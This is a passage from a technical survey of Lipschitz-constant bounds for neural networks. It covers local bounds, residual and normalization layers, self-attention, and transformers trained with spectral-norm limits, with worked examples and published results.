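| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 3,473 |

Some of this gain comes from working with the Jacobian's entries, which lets positive and negative paths cancel. This cancellation would tighten a global bound too, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the decided neurons. The true local constants of these networks are unknown, so even the last bounds may be far too large.

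Branching lowered the small MNIST network's average bound from 688 to 397 in about 50 seconds per image. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branching lowered the bound by only 0.3%. Each split settles one neuron, which makes little difference when a great many are undecided.

Shi and colleagues compared their bound with the exact local Lipschitz constant on a fully connected network small enough to compute it, with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer. The exact constant was 12.13, their bound without branching was 12.28, and the layer-norm product was 24.31. With 128 neurons per layer, LipBaB, which combines interval propagation with branching, had only reached 73.71 after a minute, above the layer-norm product of 49.39. A local method can thus give a worse bound than the product, so it is worth computing both and keeping the smaller.

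Bounds on individual entries of the Jacobian can also prove that the output rises with a particular input, which it must if the corresponding entry is positive throughout the region. Shi and colleagues used this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, varying one feature over its full range in the data and keeping the others fixed. They proved that the predicted confidence rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, and with age for 40. With RecurJac's looser bounds, the counts were 95 and 32, respectively.

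### Training neurons to stay fixed

Training can also encourage neurons not to switch near the data. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) delete the always-off neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices during training, then multiply the norms of the smaller matrices. The calculation is nearly as simple as the ordinary product.

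An ordinary ReLU's output is constant only when its input is negative. Huang and colleagues therefore clip it from above, so its output also stays constant once the input passes a threshold. Neurons with inputs above the threshold then have slope 0 and can also be deleted. In the example network, deletion alone does not tighten the bound on the ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 1), because no neuron is off. If both ReLUs stopped rising at 1, their outputs would be constant on that ball and the local Lipschitz constant would be 0. But the network would then give the same output for every input in the ball, so thresholds that are too low remove information the network needs.

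### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, a later method by Xu and Sivaranjani, applies the same idea to Euclidean balls and semidefinite bounds. ECLipsE passes a matrix M from layer to layer to limit how far each layer's output can move. The local version also uses M to find the range of each neuron's input. For a neuron with weight row w, √(wM⁻¹wᵀ) bounds how fast its input can change with the network's input. The range is centred on the neuron's input at the centre of the ball, and its half-width is this bound times the ball's radius.

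The program finds the activation's smallest and largest slopes on each range. It uses these narrower limits to choose the layer's multipliers, then computes the next M. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the program merges that layer with the next one. The rule also works for smooth activations such as tanh, whose slope varies little over a short range.

Some of the paper's formulas do not follow this rule. For tanh between −1 and 1, the printed formula gives a largest slope of 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1. Using 0.42 could produce a bound below the true constant, so a reimplementation should find the smallest and largest slopes directly.

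The method has three variants. Acc gives each neuron its own multiplier and solves a small semidefinite program for each layer. Fast also solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, but uses one multiplier for the whole layer. CF uses a formula instead, which requires lowering every positive minimum slope to 0, so an always-on neuron counts as undecided unless its whole layer is fixed.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the variants on random networks with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.01 below zero. The norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the ball is a lower limit on the local constant. For the five-layer network, this limit was 0.235 and the layer-norm product was 67. For the 30-layer network, the limit was 0.00154 and the product was 31 billion.

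| Radius | 5 layers, Acc | 5 layers, Fast | 5 layers, CF | 30 layers, Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 938,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 | 84,700 |
| 0.04 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 | 0.00903 |
| 0.008 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 | 0.00211 |
| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00221 |
| 0.00032 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00154 |

On the smallest balls, Acc and Fast match the lower limit, so their bounds are exact to the precision shown. CF's bound levels off at about 10 because CF cannot use individual always-on neurons to tighten it.

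For the 30-layer network, the Acc bound falls by a factor of more than nine million between radius 0.2 and radius 0.04. Such a sudden drop is plausible because the effect compounds from layer to layer. When more neurons in one layer are decided, the bounds on how fast the next layer's inputs can change become smaller. This narrows the ranges of those inputs, so more neurons in the next layer are decided too. On a larger ball, a few undecided neurons in early layers can leave most later neurons undecided.

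Shrinking the region can raise the bound. The 30-layer Acc bound rises slightly when the radius falls from 0.008 to 0.0016, probably because the program chooses its multipliers one layer at a time. The bound for the larger ball also holds on the smaller one, so the user can keep the lower value. Choosing multipliers layer by layer is probably also why a local bound can be worse than a global one. On a random ReLU network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, Acc gave 35.0 on a ball of radius 1, while the global bounds were 28.3 from ECLipsE and 8.3 from LipSDP-Neuron. With 25 layers of the same width, however, Acc gave 0.004 and LipSDP-Neuron gave 26.2.

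### The region a certificate needs

To certify a prediction against changes of length up to ε, a local bound must hold on the whole ball of radius ε around the input. The certified distance is therefore the smaller of the radius of the ball we analysed and the distance that the bound would allow.

The choice of radius is therefore a compromise, because a smaller ball has a tighter bound but the certified distance cannot exceed the ball's radius. Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight radii for each of 20 MNIST images, using Fast on a network trained to have small Jacobians. For the first image, a radius of 1/2 gave a certified distance of 0.0115, a radius of 1/32 gave 0.0145, and a radius of 1/64 gave 0.0156, which is the full radius. At smaller radii, the certified distance shrank with the ball.

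With the best radius for each image, the average certified distance was 0.0122, about 6.1 times the distance certified using the layer-norm product. Most of this gain did not depend on the choice of region. At radius 1/2, the bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, already 3.9 times smaller than the layer-norm product of 236. Choosing smaller regions contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6.

The certified distances are also far smaller than the changes the network appears to tolerate. An attack that could change each image by up to 0.5 raised the failure rate only to 4.25%, from about 1.9% for the smallest changes. A stronger attack might succeed more often, but most images probably tolerate changes many times larger than 0.0122. At those larger distances, too many neurons are undecided for this local bound to help.

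A local bound also has to be recomputed for every input, because the neurons' ranges depend on where the ball is centred. The layer-norm product needs only one calculation per network, after which each certificate takes milliseconds. Shi and colleagues' method took about 11 seconds per image on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 30 seconds on the larger. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take about 31 hours on the smaller network and 83 hours on the larger.

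## How are residual connections and normalization layers bounded?

So far, each layer has received only the output of the layer before it. Most modern networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalization layers, which rescale values. Both can be included in the product of layer norms. But the usual bound for a residual connection ignores any cancellation between the layer's input and output, and the worst-case constant for LayerNorm, the normalization used in transformers, is in the hundreds.

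### Multiplying along paths and adding where they meet

AutoLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, extends the product bound to any network computed as a sequence of steps, each of which may use several earlier results.

1. Set L₀ = 1 for the network's input.
2. For step k and each earlier result i that it uses, find aₖᵢ, the largest factor by which the step can stretch a change in result i while the other results stay fixed.
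3. Set Lₖ = Σ aₖᵢLᵢ, summed over those earlier results.
4. The value at the last step is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The recursion follows from the chain rule and the fact that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. In a plain network each step uses one earlier result, so the sum has a single term and AutoLip gives the product of the layers' norms. (The printed algorithm starts the sum at i = 1, which leaves out any step that uses the input directly, so it must start at 0 instead.) Weights don't depend on the input, so a step that computes Wx stretches a change in x by at most ‖W‖. If both factors depended on the input, as they do in attention, the stretch could be unlimited.

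Scaman and Virmaux give the example ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, where ω is positive. The path through the logarithm contributes ½, and the two paths through the absolute value contribute ½ and ω. Their sum, 1 + ω, is the true Lipschitz constant, because for large x the three slopes can all be close to their maximum at once.

The recursion expands into a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of the factors along it. Luo and colleagues prove the bound in this form and present it as new, although it is equivalent to AutoLip. Bounding successive sections of a chain and multiplying the results gives the same bound, because multiplying out the sums produces one term per path, though Luo and colleagues describe it as significantly tighter. They also give a useful rule for layers that join two outputs end to end instead of adding them, which combines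 constants a and b into √(a² + b²).

### Residual blocks

A residual block computes x + g(x), where the branch g usually contains two or three layers. The skip path contributes 1 and the branch contributes Lip(g), so the block's constant is at most 1 + Lip(g). Multiplying the bounds of ten blocks gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if each branch has constant 1, or 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 if each has constant 0.5. If each of n blocks has branch constant 1/n, the bound stays below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth.

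The bound 1 + Lip(g) is exact if the branch g reinforces the skip path. The block x + ReLU(x) doubles every positive input, so ten of them stretch changes by a factor of 1,024, which matches the bound. But if g(x) = −x, the branch cancels the skip path and the block always outputs 0, so its true constant is 0 while the bound is 2. Ten blocks of the form x − ReLU(x) have a true constant of 1 and a bound of 1,024. A branch has the same Lipschitz constant whether we add it or subtract it, so no formula that uses only Lip(g) can account for the cancellation. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that it is hard to improve on 1 + Lip(g) without assuming more about the branch.

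If the branch has the form W₂ReLU(W₁x), splitting ReLU in half, as LipLT does, recovers some of the cancellation. The linear half merges with the skip path, which gives the bound

‖I + ½W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

For x − ReLU(x), this is ½ + ½ = 1, the true constant.

Another remedy is to replace the residual block with a weighted average, (1 − t)x + t·g(x), with t between 0 and 1. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the block, and so does any stack of these blocks. The drawback is that the skip path shrinks changes in its input. With t = ½ it halves them, so after ten blocks only 1/1,024 of a change remains unless the g branches also pass it on.

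### Convex potential layers

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, keep the full skip path and design the branch so that it can never lengthen a change. Their convex potential layer computes

x − hWᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖²,

where σ is ReLU or another activation with slopes between 0 and 1. The branch without its factor h is the gradient of a convex function, the "potential", so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Slope restriction proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1:

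1. Change the input by δ. The neurons' inputs change by Wδ, their outputs by some vector z, and the layer's output by δ − hWᵀz.
2. The squared length of the output change is ‖δ‖² − 2h·zᵀWδ + h²‖Wᵀz‖².
3. Adding up the slope restriction inequalities for all neurons gives zᵀWδ ≥ ‖z‖². Also, ‖Wᵀz‖² is at most ‖W‖²‖z‖².
4. The squared length is therefore at most ‖δ‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖z‖².
5. The bracket is never negative if h ≤ 2/‖W‖², so the output change is never longer than δ.

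With a single neuron of weight 1, the layer is x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. With the matrix W₁ of the example network, h is 0.382 and the branch has constant 2, so AutoLip gives 1 + 2 = 3. Splitting ReLU in half lowers the bound to 1.85, and the true constant is 1. Meunier and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,000 of these layers. At 1,000 layers, AutoLip's bound would be about 10⁴⁷⁷.

The guarantee fails if the program underestimates ‖W‖, because the step h is then too long. Meunier and colleagues estimate the norm by power iteration, with one round per training step and 100 rounds before certifying. If the estimate is too low by a fraction e, the layer's constant can reach 2/(1 − e)² − 1. If each of the 135 layers of their largest network had the 0.14% error that Delattre and colleagues found after 100 rounds, the network's bound would be 2.1 instead of 1. The actual errors are probably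 smaller, since the program carries its vectors over from training. Gram iteration would avoid the problem because it can only overestimate the norm, which shortens the step.

The product of these layers' constants can still be a loose bound. Each layer may shrink most changes to its input, so the network's true constant can be well below 1. Meunier and colleagues suspect that this makes their certificates smaller than they could be.

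They also argue, incorrectly, that linear layers of this type cannot represent some linear maps with constant 1 at any depth. With shorter steps allowed, such layers can represent every symmetric matrix of norm at most 1. A stack of them can therefore represent any square matrix of norm at most 1, because any such matrix is an orthogonal matrix times a symmetric one of norm at most 1, and every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections, which are symmetric. For nonlinear functions, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* combines similar residual layers with constrained affine maps to prove density results, which show that a family of networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired.

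### SDP-based Lipschitz layers

The convex potential layer uses the same step for every neuron. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give each neuron its own positive number tᵢ. With these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix T, the layer computes

x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b),

and its constant is at most 1 whenever T − WWᵀ is positive semidefinite. The proof is the same as before, except that we divide each neuron's inequality by tᵢ before adding them up. Setting every tᵢ to ‖W‖² gives the convex potential layer.

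Araujo and colleagues avoid solving a semidefinite program by using the formula

tᵢ = Σⱼ |(WWᵀ)ᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ,

where training can choose any positive numbers q. This also removes the need for power iteration. For W₁, equal values of q give t₁ = 6 and t₂ = 4, while the convex potential layer uses 5.236 for both. A smaller tᵢ means a longer step, so the second neuron gains influence and the first loses some. Setting q₂/q₁ to 0.618 makes both equal to 5.236, which recovers the convex potential layer.

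The original code had a flaw much like the one in the GloRo certifier. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the denominator, which can make tᵢ too small. For a single neuron with weight 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, t is ½ instead of 1, and the layer becomes x − 4ReLU(x), which has Lipschitz constant 3. Kai Hu and colleagues found the error. Araujo and colleagues added corrected results in an erratum, where the largest network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at distance 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21%. One fix is to write each q as an exponential, which is always positive.

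They also give a condition for layers of the more general form Hx + Gσ(Wx + b). The constant is at most 1 if some diagonal matrix Λ with non-negative entries makes

[[I − HᵀH, −HᵀG − WᵀΛ], [−GᵀH − ΛW, 2Λ − GᵀG]]

positive semidefinite. With H = 0, this is the condition from LipSDP for one hidden layer and a bound of 1. Replacing the first I with γI proves a bound of √γ, so the same condition can tighten the bound for a residual block that someone has already trained, with H = I.

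### Batch normalization

During training, batch normalization rescales each neuron's values using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. At inference it uses a stored mean m and variance s² for each neuron:

y = a(x − m)/√(s² + ε) + c.

The gain a and offset c are learned, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. None of these numbers depends on the input, so the layer multiplies each neuron by a fixed number, a/√(s² + ε), and adds a constant. These multipliers form the diagonal of a matrix S, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of their absolute values.

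Multiplying the bound by this constant is valid but often makes it looser than necessary. If no activation separates the normalization from a weight matrix W, merging the two is better because ‖SW‖ is never larger than ‖S‖·‖W‖. Suppose W multiplies one input by 1,000 and the other by 1, and both inputs have variance 1. The stored variances are then 1,000,000 and 1, so with unit gains the multipliers are 0.001 and 1. The product of the separate norms is 1,000, but SW is the identity matrix, which has norm 1. For W₁ with independent inputs of variance 1, the stored variances are 4 and 2. The product of the separate norms is 1.618, while the merged matrix has norm 1.307.

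### LayerNorm

LayerNorm computes the mean and variance from the entries of the vector it is normalizing, so its multiplier changes with the input. Let x have d entries, let c be x with its mean subtracted from every entry, and let v = ‖c‖²/d be the variance. With unit gain and no offset,

LayerNorm(x) = c/√(v + ε).

To find its Lipschitz constant, consider a small change in x:

1. Subtracting the mean never lengthens the change, so we only need to follow the change in c.
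2. If the change is perpendicular to c, the variance stays the same to first order, and the layer stretches the change by 1/√(v + ε).
3. If the change is along c, the variance changes too. The factor is then ε/(v + ε)^(3/2), which is never larger than the factor in step 2.
4. The stretch is therefore at most 1/√(v + ε). This is largest at v = 0, when all entries of x are equal, and the Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε.

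With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant is 316. For example, the layer leaves the zero vector unchanged but turns (0.001, 0, −0.001) into (0.306, 0, −0.306). A 12-block transformer typically has two LayerNorms per block, and these 24 layers alone multiply the bound by 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe LayerNorm's gain as diverging when the variance vanishes, but this is exactly true only for ε = 0.

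If 24 LayerNorms followed each other directly, they would stretch changes around an input with equal entries by a factor of 10⁶⁰, so the figure is not just an artefact of multiplying. But this could happen only for changes of size around 10⁻⁶⁰, because the output of LayerNorm is never longer than √d.

A lower limit on the variance makes the bound much smaller. If every vector that enters the layer has variance at least v, the constant is at most 1/√(v + ε). (The straight line between two such vectors may pass through lower variances, but the bound still holds for the two endpoints.)

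| Minimum variance | Constant of one LayerNorm | Contribution of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.0001 | 95 | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10²⁴ |
| 0.25 | 2 | 17 million |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a local bound, we can calculate the minimum variance within a ball around the vector that enters LayerNorm. If a vector with d entries moves by at most ρ, its standard deviation falls by at most ρ/√d. For example, a vector with 768 entries and variance 1 that moves by at most 1 keeps a standard deviation of at least 0.964, so LayerNorm's constant on that ball is at most 1.04. For a LayerNorm deeper in the network, ρ is the radius of the input ball multiplied by the bound for all the earlier layers. If that bound is large, the minimum variance may be 0, and the constant returns to 316.

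A global bound needs a different normalization layer. LipsFormer, which Brau and colleagues describe as a transformer with a Lipschitz replacement for every component, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Centring is multiplication by a fixed matrix of norm 1, so with unit gain, 24 such layers multiply the bound by 1 for every input. The matrix can also be merged into a neighbouring weight matrix, as in batch normalization. However, centring doesn't bring vectors to a common scale, so it can't stop large values from growing as they pass through the network.

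## Does attention have a layer norm to multiply?

A self-attention layer lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a sequence. In its standard form it has no finite Lipschitz constant, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an infinite bound for a standard transformer. To get a finite bound, we have to restrict the inputs or change the layer.

The input to self-attention is a sequence of n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, called tokens, which represent pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token xᵢ, the layer does the following:

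1. It gives every token xⱼ a score, the dot product of Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ divided by √d. Q and K are weight matrices, and d is the length of the vectors they produce.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The function that does this is softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials.
3. It outputs the weighted average of the vectors Vxⱼ, where V is a third weight matrix.

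Writing A for QᵀK/√d, the score is xᵢᵀAxⱼ. Most transformers run several of these calculations, called heads, side by side and combine the results.

### Why the constant is infinite

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. Their proof sets one token to zero, which makes all of that token's scores zero, so it gives every token the same weight. If the token moves slightly, the weights change, and they change faster the more spread out the other tokens are. The Jacobian therefore contains the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

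Two tokens are enough to show this. Let each token be a single number, set all the weights to 1, and let the tokens be 0 and s. The first output is s/2, and it changes with the first token at a rate of

½ + s²/4.

This is 25.5 for s = 10 and 2,500.5 for s = 100. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases to the queries and keys (the vectors Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ) does not help.

Softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, although some papers use 1, as Luo and colleagues point out. With two weights p and 1 − p, the norm of its Jacobian is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. In the example, one factor of s comes from before softmax, where moving the first token changes the second score at rate s, and the other comes from after softmax, where the weights multiply values that are s apart. Using 1/2 instead of 1 halves a bound for attention on limited inputs, but does not make the global constant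 finite.

### Bounds for limited inputs

If no token is longer than some R, attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues note this but warn that the constant could still be very large. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit bound for a single head:

√3 ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

For large R, this grows like R²√n. The factor √n arises because one token can influence every output. If V is the identity matrix and the attention weights for all n outputs are entirely on the first token, moving that token by 1 moves each output by 1, so the whole output moves by √n. By contrast, if all tokens are identical, the norm of the Jacobian is 1.

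Castin and colleagues prove that the worst-case Lipschitz constant does grow like √n up to a sequence length exponential in R². In the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2, that limit is around 10⁸⁶ tokens or more, so the result covers every practical sequence. They also find inputs for which the constant grows like R². Their proof that both rates can occur together covers only sequences near that length limit, so the combined rate R²√n may be too pessimistic for ordinary sequences.

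A second bound does not depend on sequence length, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖R²), which makes it far larger in practice. In masked attention, which text generators use, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first bound then holds with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which roughly halves it when R is large.

These bounds use only the sizes of the weights and tokens. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, also use the attention weights at a given input. Let P be the matrix of these weights, X the matrix of tokens, and m the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over the rows of P. The Jacobian of a head then has norm at most

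‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2m‖X‖²‖A‖).

The number m is 1/2 if some token divides its attention equally between two others. It is close to 0 if every token attends to just one, and 1/n if every token spreads its attention evenly. Yudin and colleagues bound each row's contribution by p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the row's two largest weights. On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, this formula overestimated the norm of the softmax Jacobian by only 3.5% on average.

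The table compares the bounds, including one from Specformer, a method for training robust vision transformers. The last column shows each formula applied to the example with tokens 0 and 10.

| Bound | Inputs covered | Growth with n | Growth with R | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specformer | one input | n³ | R² | 1,200 |
| Castin and colleagues | all tokens up to length R | √n | R² | 520 |
| Castin and colleagues, independent of n | all tokens up to length R | none | exponential in R² | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |
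| Yudin and colleagues, without attention weights | all tokens up to length R | √n | R² | 284 |
| Yudin and colleagues, with attention weights | one input | up to n | R², multiplied by m | 101 |
| Actual norm of the Jacobian | one input | | | 25.5 |

The bound with attention weights grows faster with n than the bound from Castin and colleagues, but it can still be smaller when m is small. Yudin and colleagues compared these two bounds and Specformer's on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. Averaged over the heads and layers of ViT-L, theirs was considerably smaller than the other two. However, it bounds the Jacobian only at the input where we calculate it. To use it in a certificate, we would also have to bound how much the attention weights can change within a ball around that input.

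Measurements on text suggest that attention is less sensitive on typical inputs than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues used power iteration to estimate the Jacobian's norm for passages of n tokens, with n from 2 to 100. In BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4). It grew like √n on inputs designed to make it large. The tokens in these inputs were about the usual size for BERT but had to be several times larger for GPT-2. In pretrained GPT-2, however, the norm sometimes grew faster than √n on text, apparently because longer passages also produced tokens of a different size.

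In most transformers, LayerNorm provides the limit R. With unit gain, R is √768 ≈ 27.7 for BERT, whose tokens have 768 entries. R² is then 768, and with 100 tokens and ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the bound from Castin and colleagues is about 27,000 for a single head. Multiplying that bound over twelve layers gives about 10⁵³, before counting LayerNorm's own constant, which can be in the hundreds. Without LayerNorm, R must come from a bound on the earlier layers and can grow with depth.

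### Attention with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a distance. Their L2 attention gives token xⱼ a weight proportional to

exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖²/√d).

They require Q = K, so each token is at distance 0 from itself. Distant tokens then receive almost no weight, so they can't add much to the variance. In the two-token example, the first output now changes with the first token at a rate of at most 1.30, however large s is. If Q and K can differ, the constant can be infinite again.

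The bound for L2 attention holds without any limit on the inputs, but it grows with the sequence length n, like log n in the ℓ∞ norm and √n log n in the Euclidean norm. Both versions are also multiplied by the norms of the weight matrices. For 1,000 tokens and heads of width 64, the factor in front of those norms is about 18 in the ℓ∞ norm and 74 in the Euclidean norm.

Kim and colleagues tested how this change affects performance by training transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Replacing the dot product with a distance barely changed the loss, and setting Q = K raised it slightly. Dividing each attention layer by its ℓ∞ bound, so that its Lipschitz constant was at most 1, raised the loss more, but adding layers removed most of the increase. With a fixed learning rate, the best loss was 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.008 for L2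 attention and 1.029 for the version divided by its bound. The dot-product model failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the other two trained stably up to 18, the most that fitted on one GPU.

Another change is to divide the dot product by d instead of √d. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) takes this from Large and colleagues (2024). Two random vectors with entries of typical size 1 have a dot product of about √d, but two identical ones have a dot product of d. Dividing by d therefore keeps the scores at most 1 even when the vectors align.

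The constant for this version uses a different norm. A token's size is its root mean square (RMS), its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries, and a sequence's size is that of its largest token. If the queries, keys and values all have size at most 1, the output of attention changes by at most the sum of the changes in the three, so the constant is 1. The same input feeds all three, so that sum can be three times the change in the input, and Newhouse and colleagues divide the output by 3 to compensate. The constant doesn't depend on sequence length because a weighted average of tokens is never larger than the largest token.

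For larger inputs, the constant can rise to the size of the values times the size of the queries or keys, whichever is larger. So dividing by d doesn't remove the quadratic growth, and a global bound still needs a limit on the size of the tokens.

### Holding the weight norms down

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with a limit on the norm of every weight matrix, and removed LayerNorm and the other usual stability measures. The norm they use is the largest factor by which a matrix can increase a vector's RMS size. For a square matrix, this is the spectral norm.

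The choice of optimizer matters because each training step adds an update to the weights. AdamW, the usual optimizer, does not control the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, a newer one, can keep that norm below the learning rate η. If weight decay also shrinks the weights by a fraction λη per step, a matrix of norm w has norm at most w(1 − λη) + η after the step, so its norm can never grow past 1/λ.

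They also tested methods that act on the norm directly. Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix, including directions it barely stretches. Their own method, spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the large singular values. It replaces each singular value σ with τ = σ − ασ³, then replaces τ with τ + ατ³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. The program sets α so that each step removes at least as much as Muon could have added. A third method, spectral hard cap, lowers every singular value above the limit to approximately the limit.

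In a sweep of 2,400 small networks, Muon gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. For example, two fully connected networks each classified 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the one trained with Muon and spectral soft cap had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay.

### Assembling the bound

The bound for a whole transformer takes two passes through the network. The first finds the largest possible token size at every layer, starting from token vectors of size at most 1. The second uses these sizes to bound each block's constant:

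- A fully connected block has two weight matrices with a GELU between them. Newhouse and colleagues divide GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope, so the block's constant is at most the product of the two matrix norms.
- An attention block's constant follows from the sizes of its queries, keys and values and the norms of its matrices.
- Each block joins the skip path as a weighted average, with weight 1/N for the block, where N is the number of blocks. If the bound so far is L and the block's constant is B, the new bound is L(1 − 1/N + B/N).

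Their formula for the fully connected block divides by 1.1289 a second time, which seems to be a slip because the activation already has Lipschitz constant 1. Correcting this would raise the bound by at most a factor of 4.3 in the larger model described below, which has 12 such blocks.

If every matrix has norm 1, no token grows and every block has constant at most 1, so depth does not increase the bound. With larger norms, it grows extremely fast. In the larger model with every norm at 16, the formulas allow tokens of size above 10¹⁸ by the last attention block. An attention block's constant grows with the square of the token size, and the final bound multiplies the contributions of all the blocks, so its exponent grows roughly with the square of the depth.

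### Results on text

The smaller model has about 2 million parameters and predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works. With a bound below 2, it reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. A published baseline that was larger and trained for longer had a loss of 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their lowest loss was 1.20, with a bound of 6.02.

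The larger model has 145 million parameters and predicts the next token of internet text. The baseline comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The last column gives the largest entry in any of the network's internal vectors.

| Model | Norm limit | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
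| Speedrun baseline | none | none | infinite | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | spectral hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | spectral soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
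| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the baseline. Its loss of 5.047 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline's loss of 3.28. The model that matched the baseline needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The same architecture failed to train without limits on its weights.

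LipsFormer, an earlier transformer built from Lipschitz components, has a finite Lipschitz constant but does not limit its weights during training. Its attention normalizes the queries and keys, with a small ε to avoid dividing by zero, and its bound contains 1/√ε. The official code sets ε to 0, which would make the bound infinite, so Newhouse and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ instead. One term of the bound for a single attention layer is then about 390 million times the norm of the key matrix.

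Even the smallest bound isn't strictly proven. Spectral normalization used only two rounds of power iteration, and Newhouse and colleagues report that the weight norms exceeded their limits by around 10%. A bound calculated from those limits before training can therefore be too low.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is worth

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ proves that the network's sensitivity is finite, which no one can prove for a transformer with unrestricted dot-product attention, but it is useless as a certificate. Even if the correct token's output exceeded every other token's by 10, the certified input change would be on the order of 10⁻²⁶³. The smallest positive number that float32 can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate would cover only the original input.

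The bound also does not show that the model is sensitive. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal entry was 160, far below the sizes the worst-case calculation allows. This suggests that the bound is very loose, but the size of the entries does not measure sensitivity, and the true Lipschitz constant is unknown.

A bound of 10 is meaningful for slight changes to the token vectors, but an attacker who edits text has to replace whole tokens. Each vector has size at most 1, so a replacement can move it by up to 2, and the bound then allows the outputs to change by 20 in RMS size. In that model the final vectors also have size at most 1, and the output layer multiplies them by 8. If its matrix keeps to the norm limit of 1, any two sets of outputs differ by at most 16, so the Lipschitz bound adds no further restriction for the largest replacements.

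## What happens when a network is trained to keep the product small?

Limits on a transformer's weight norms keep its bound finite but can make the model less accurate. Part of the lost accuracy comes from limiting the network's sensitivity. Another part may come only from the looseness of the bound, because a limit on the product also rules out networks whose true Lipschitz constant is small. Researchers disagree about how much of this second loss training can avoid.

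### Four ways to limit the norms

Training can control a spectral norm because its gradient is simple. The norm of W is the largest value of uᵀWv over all vectors u and v of length 1, and the first left and right singular vectors reach it. A slight change to W also changes these vectors, but they are already the best choice, so this has no first-order effect on the norm. The gradient is therefore the matrix uvᵀ, provided that the largest singular value is unique. For W₁ in the example network,

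uvᵀ = [[0.828, 0.196], [0.512, 0.121]],

so raising the top-left weight from 2 to 2.01 raises the norm by about 0.0083.

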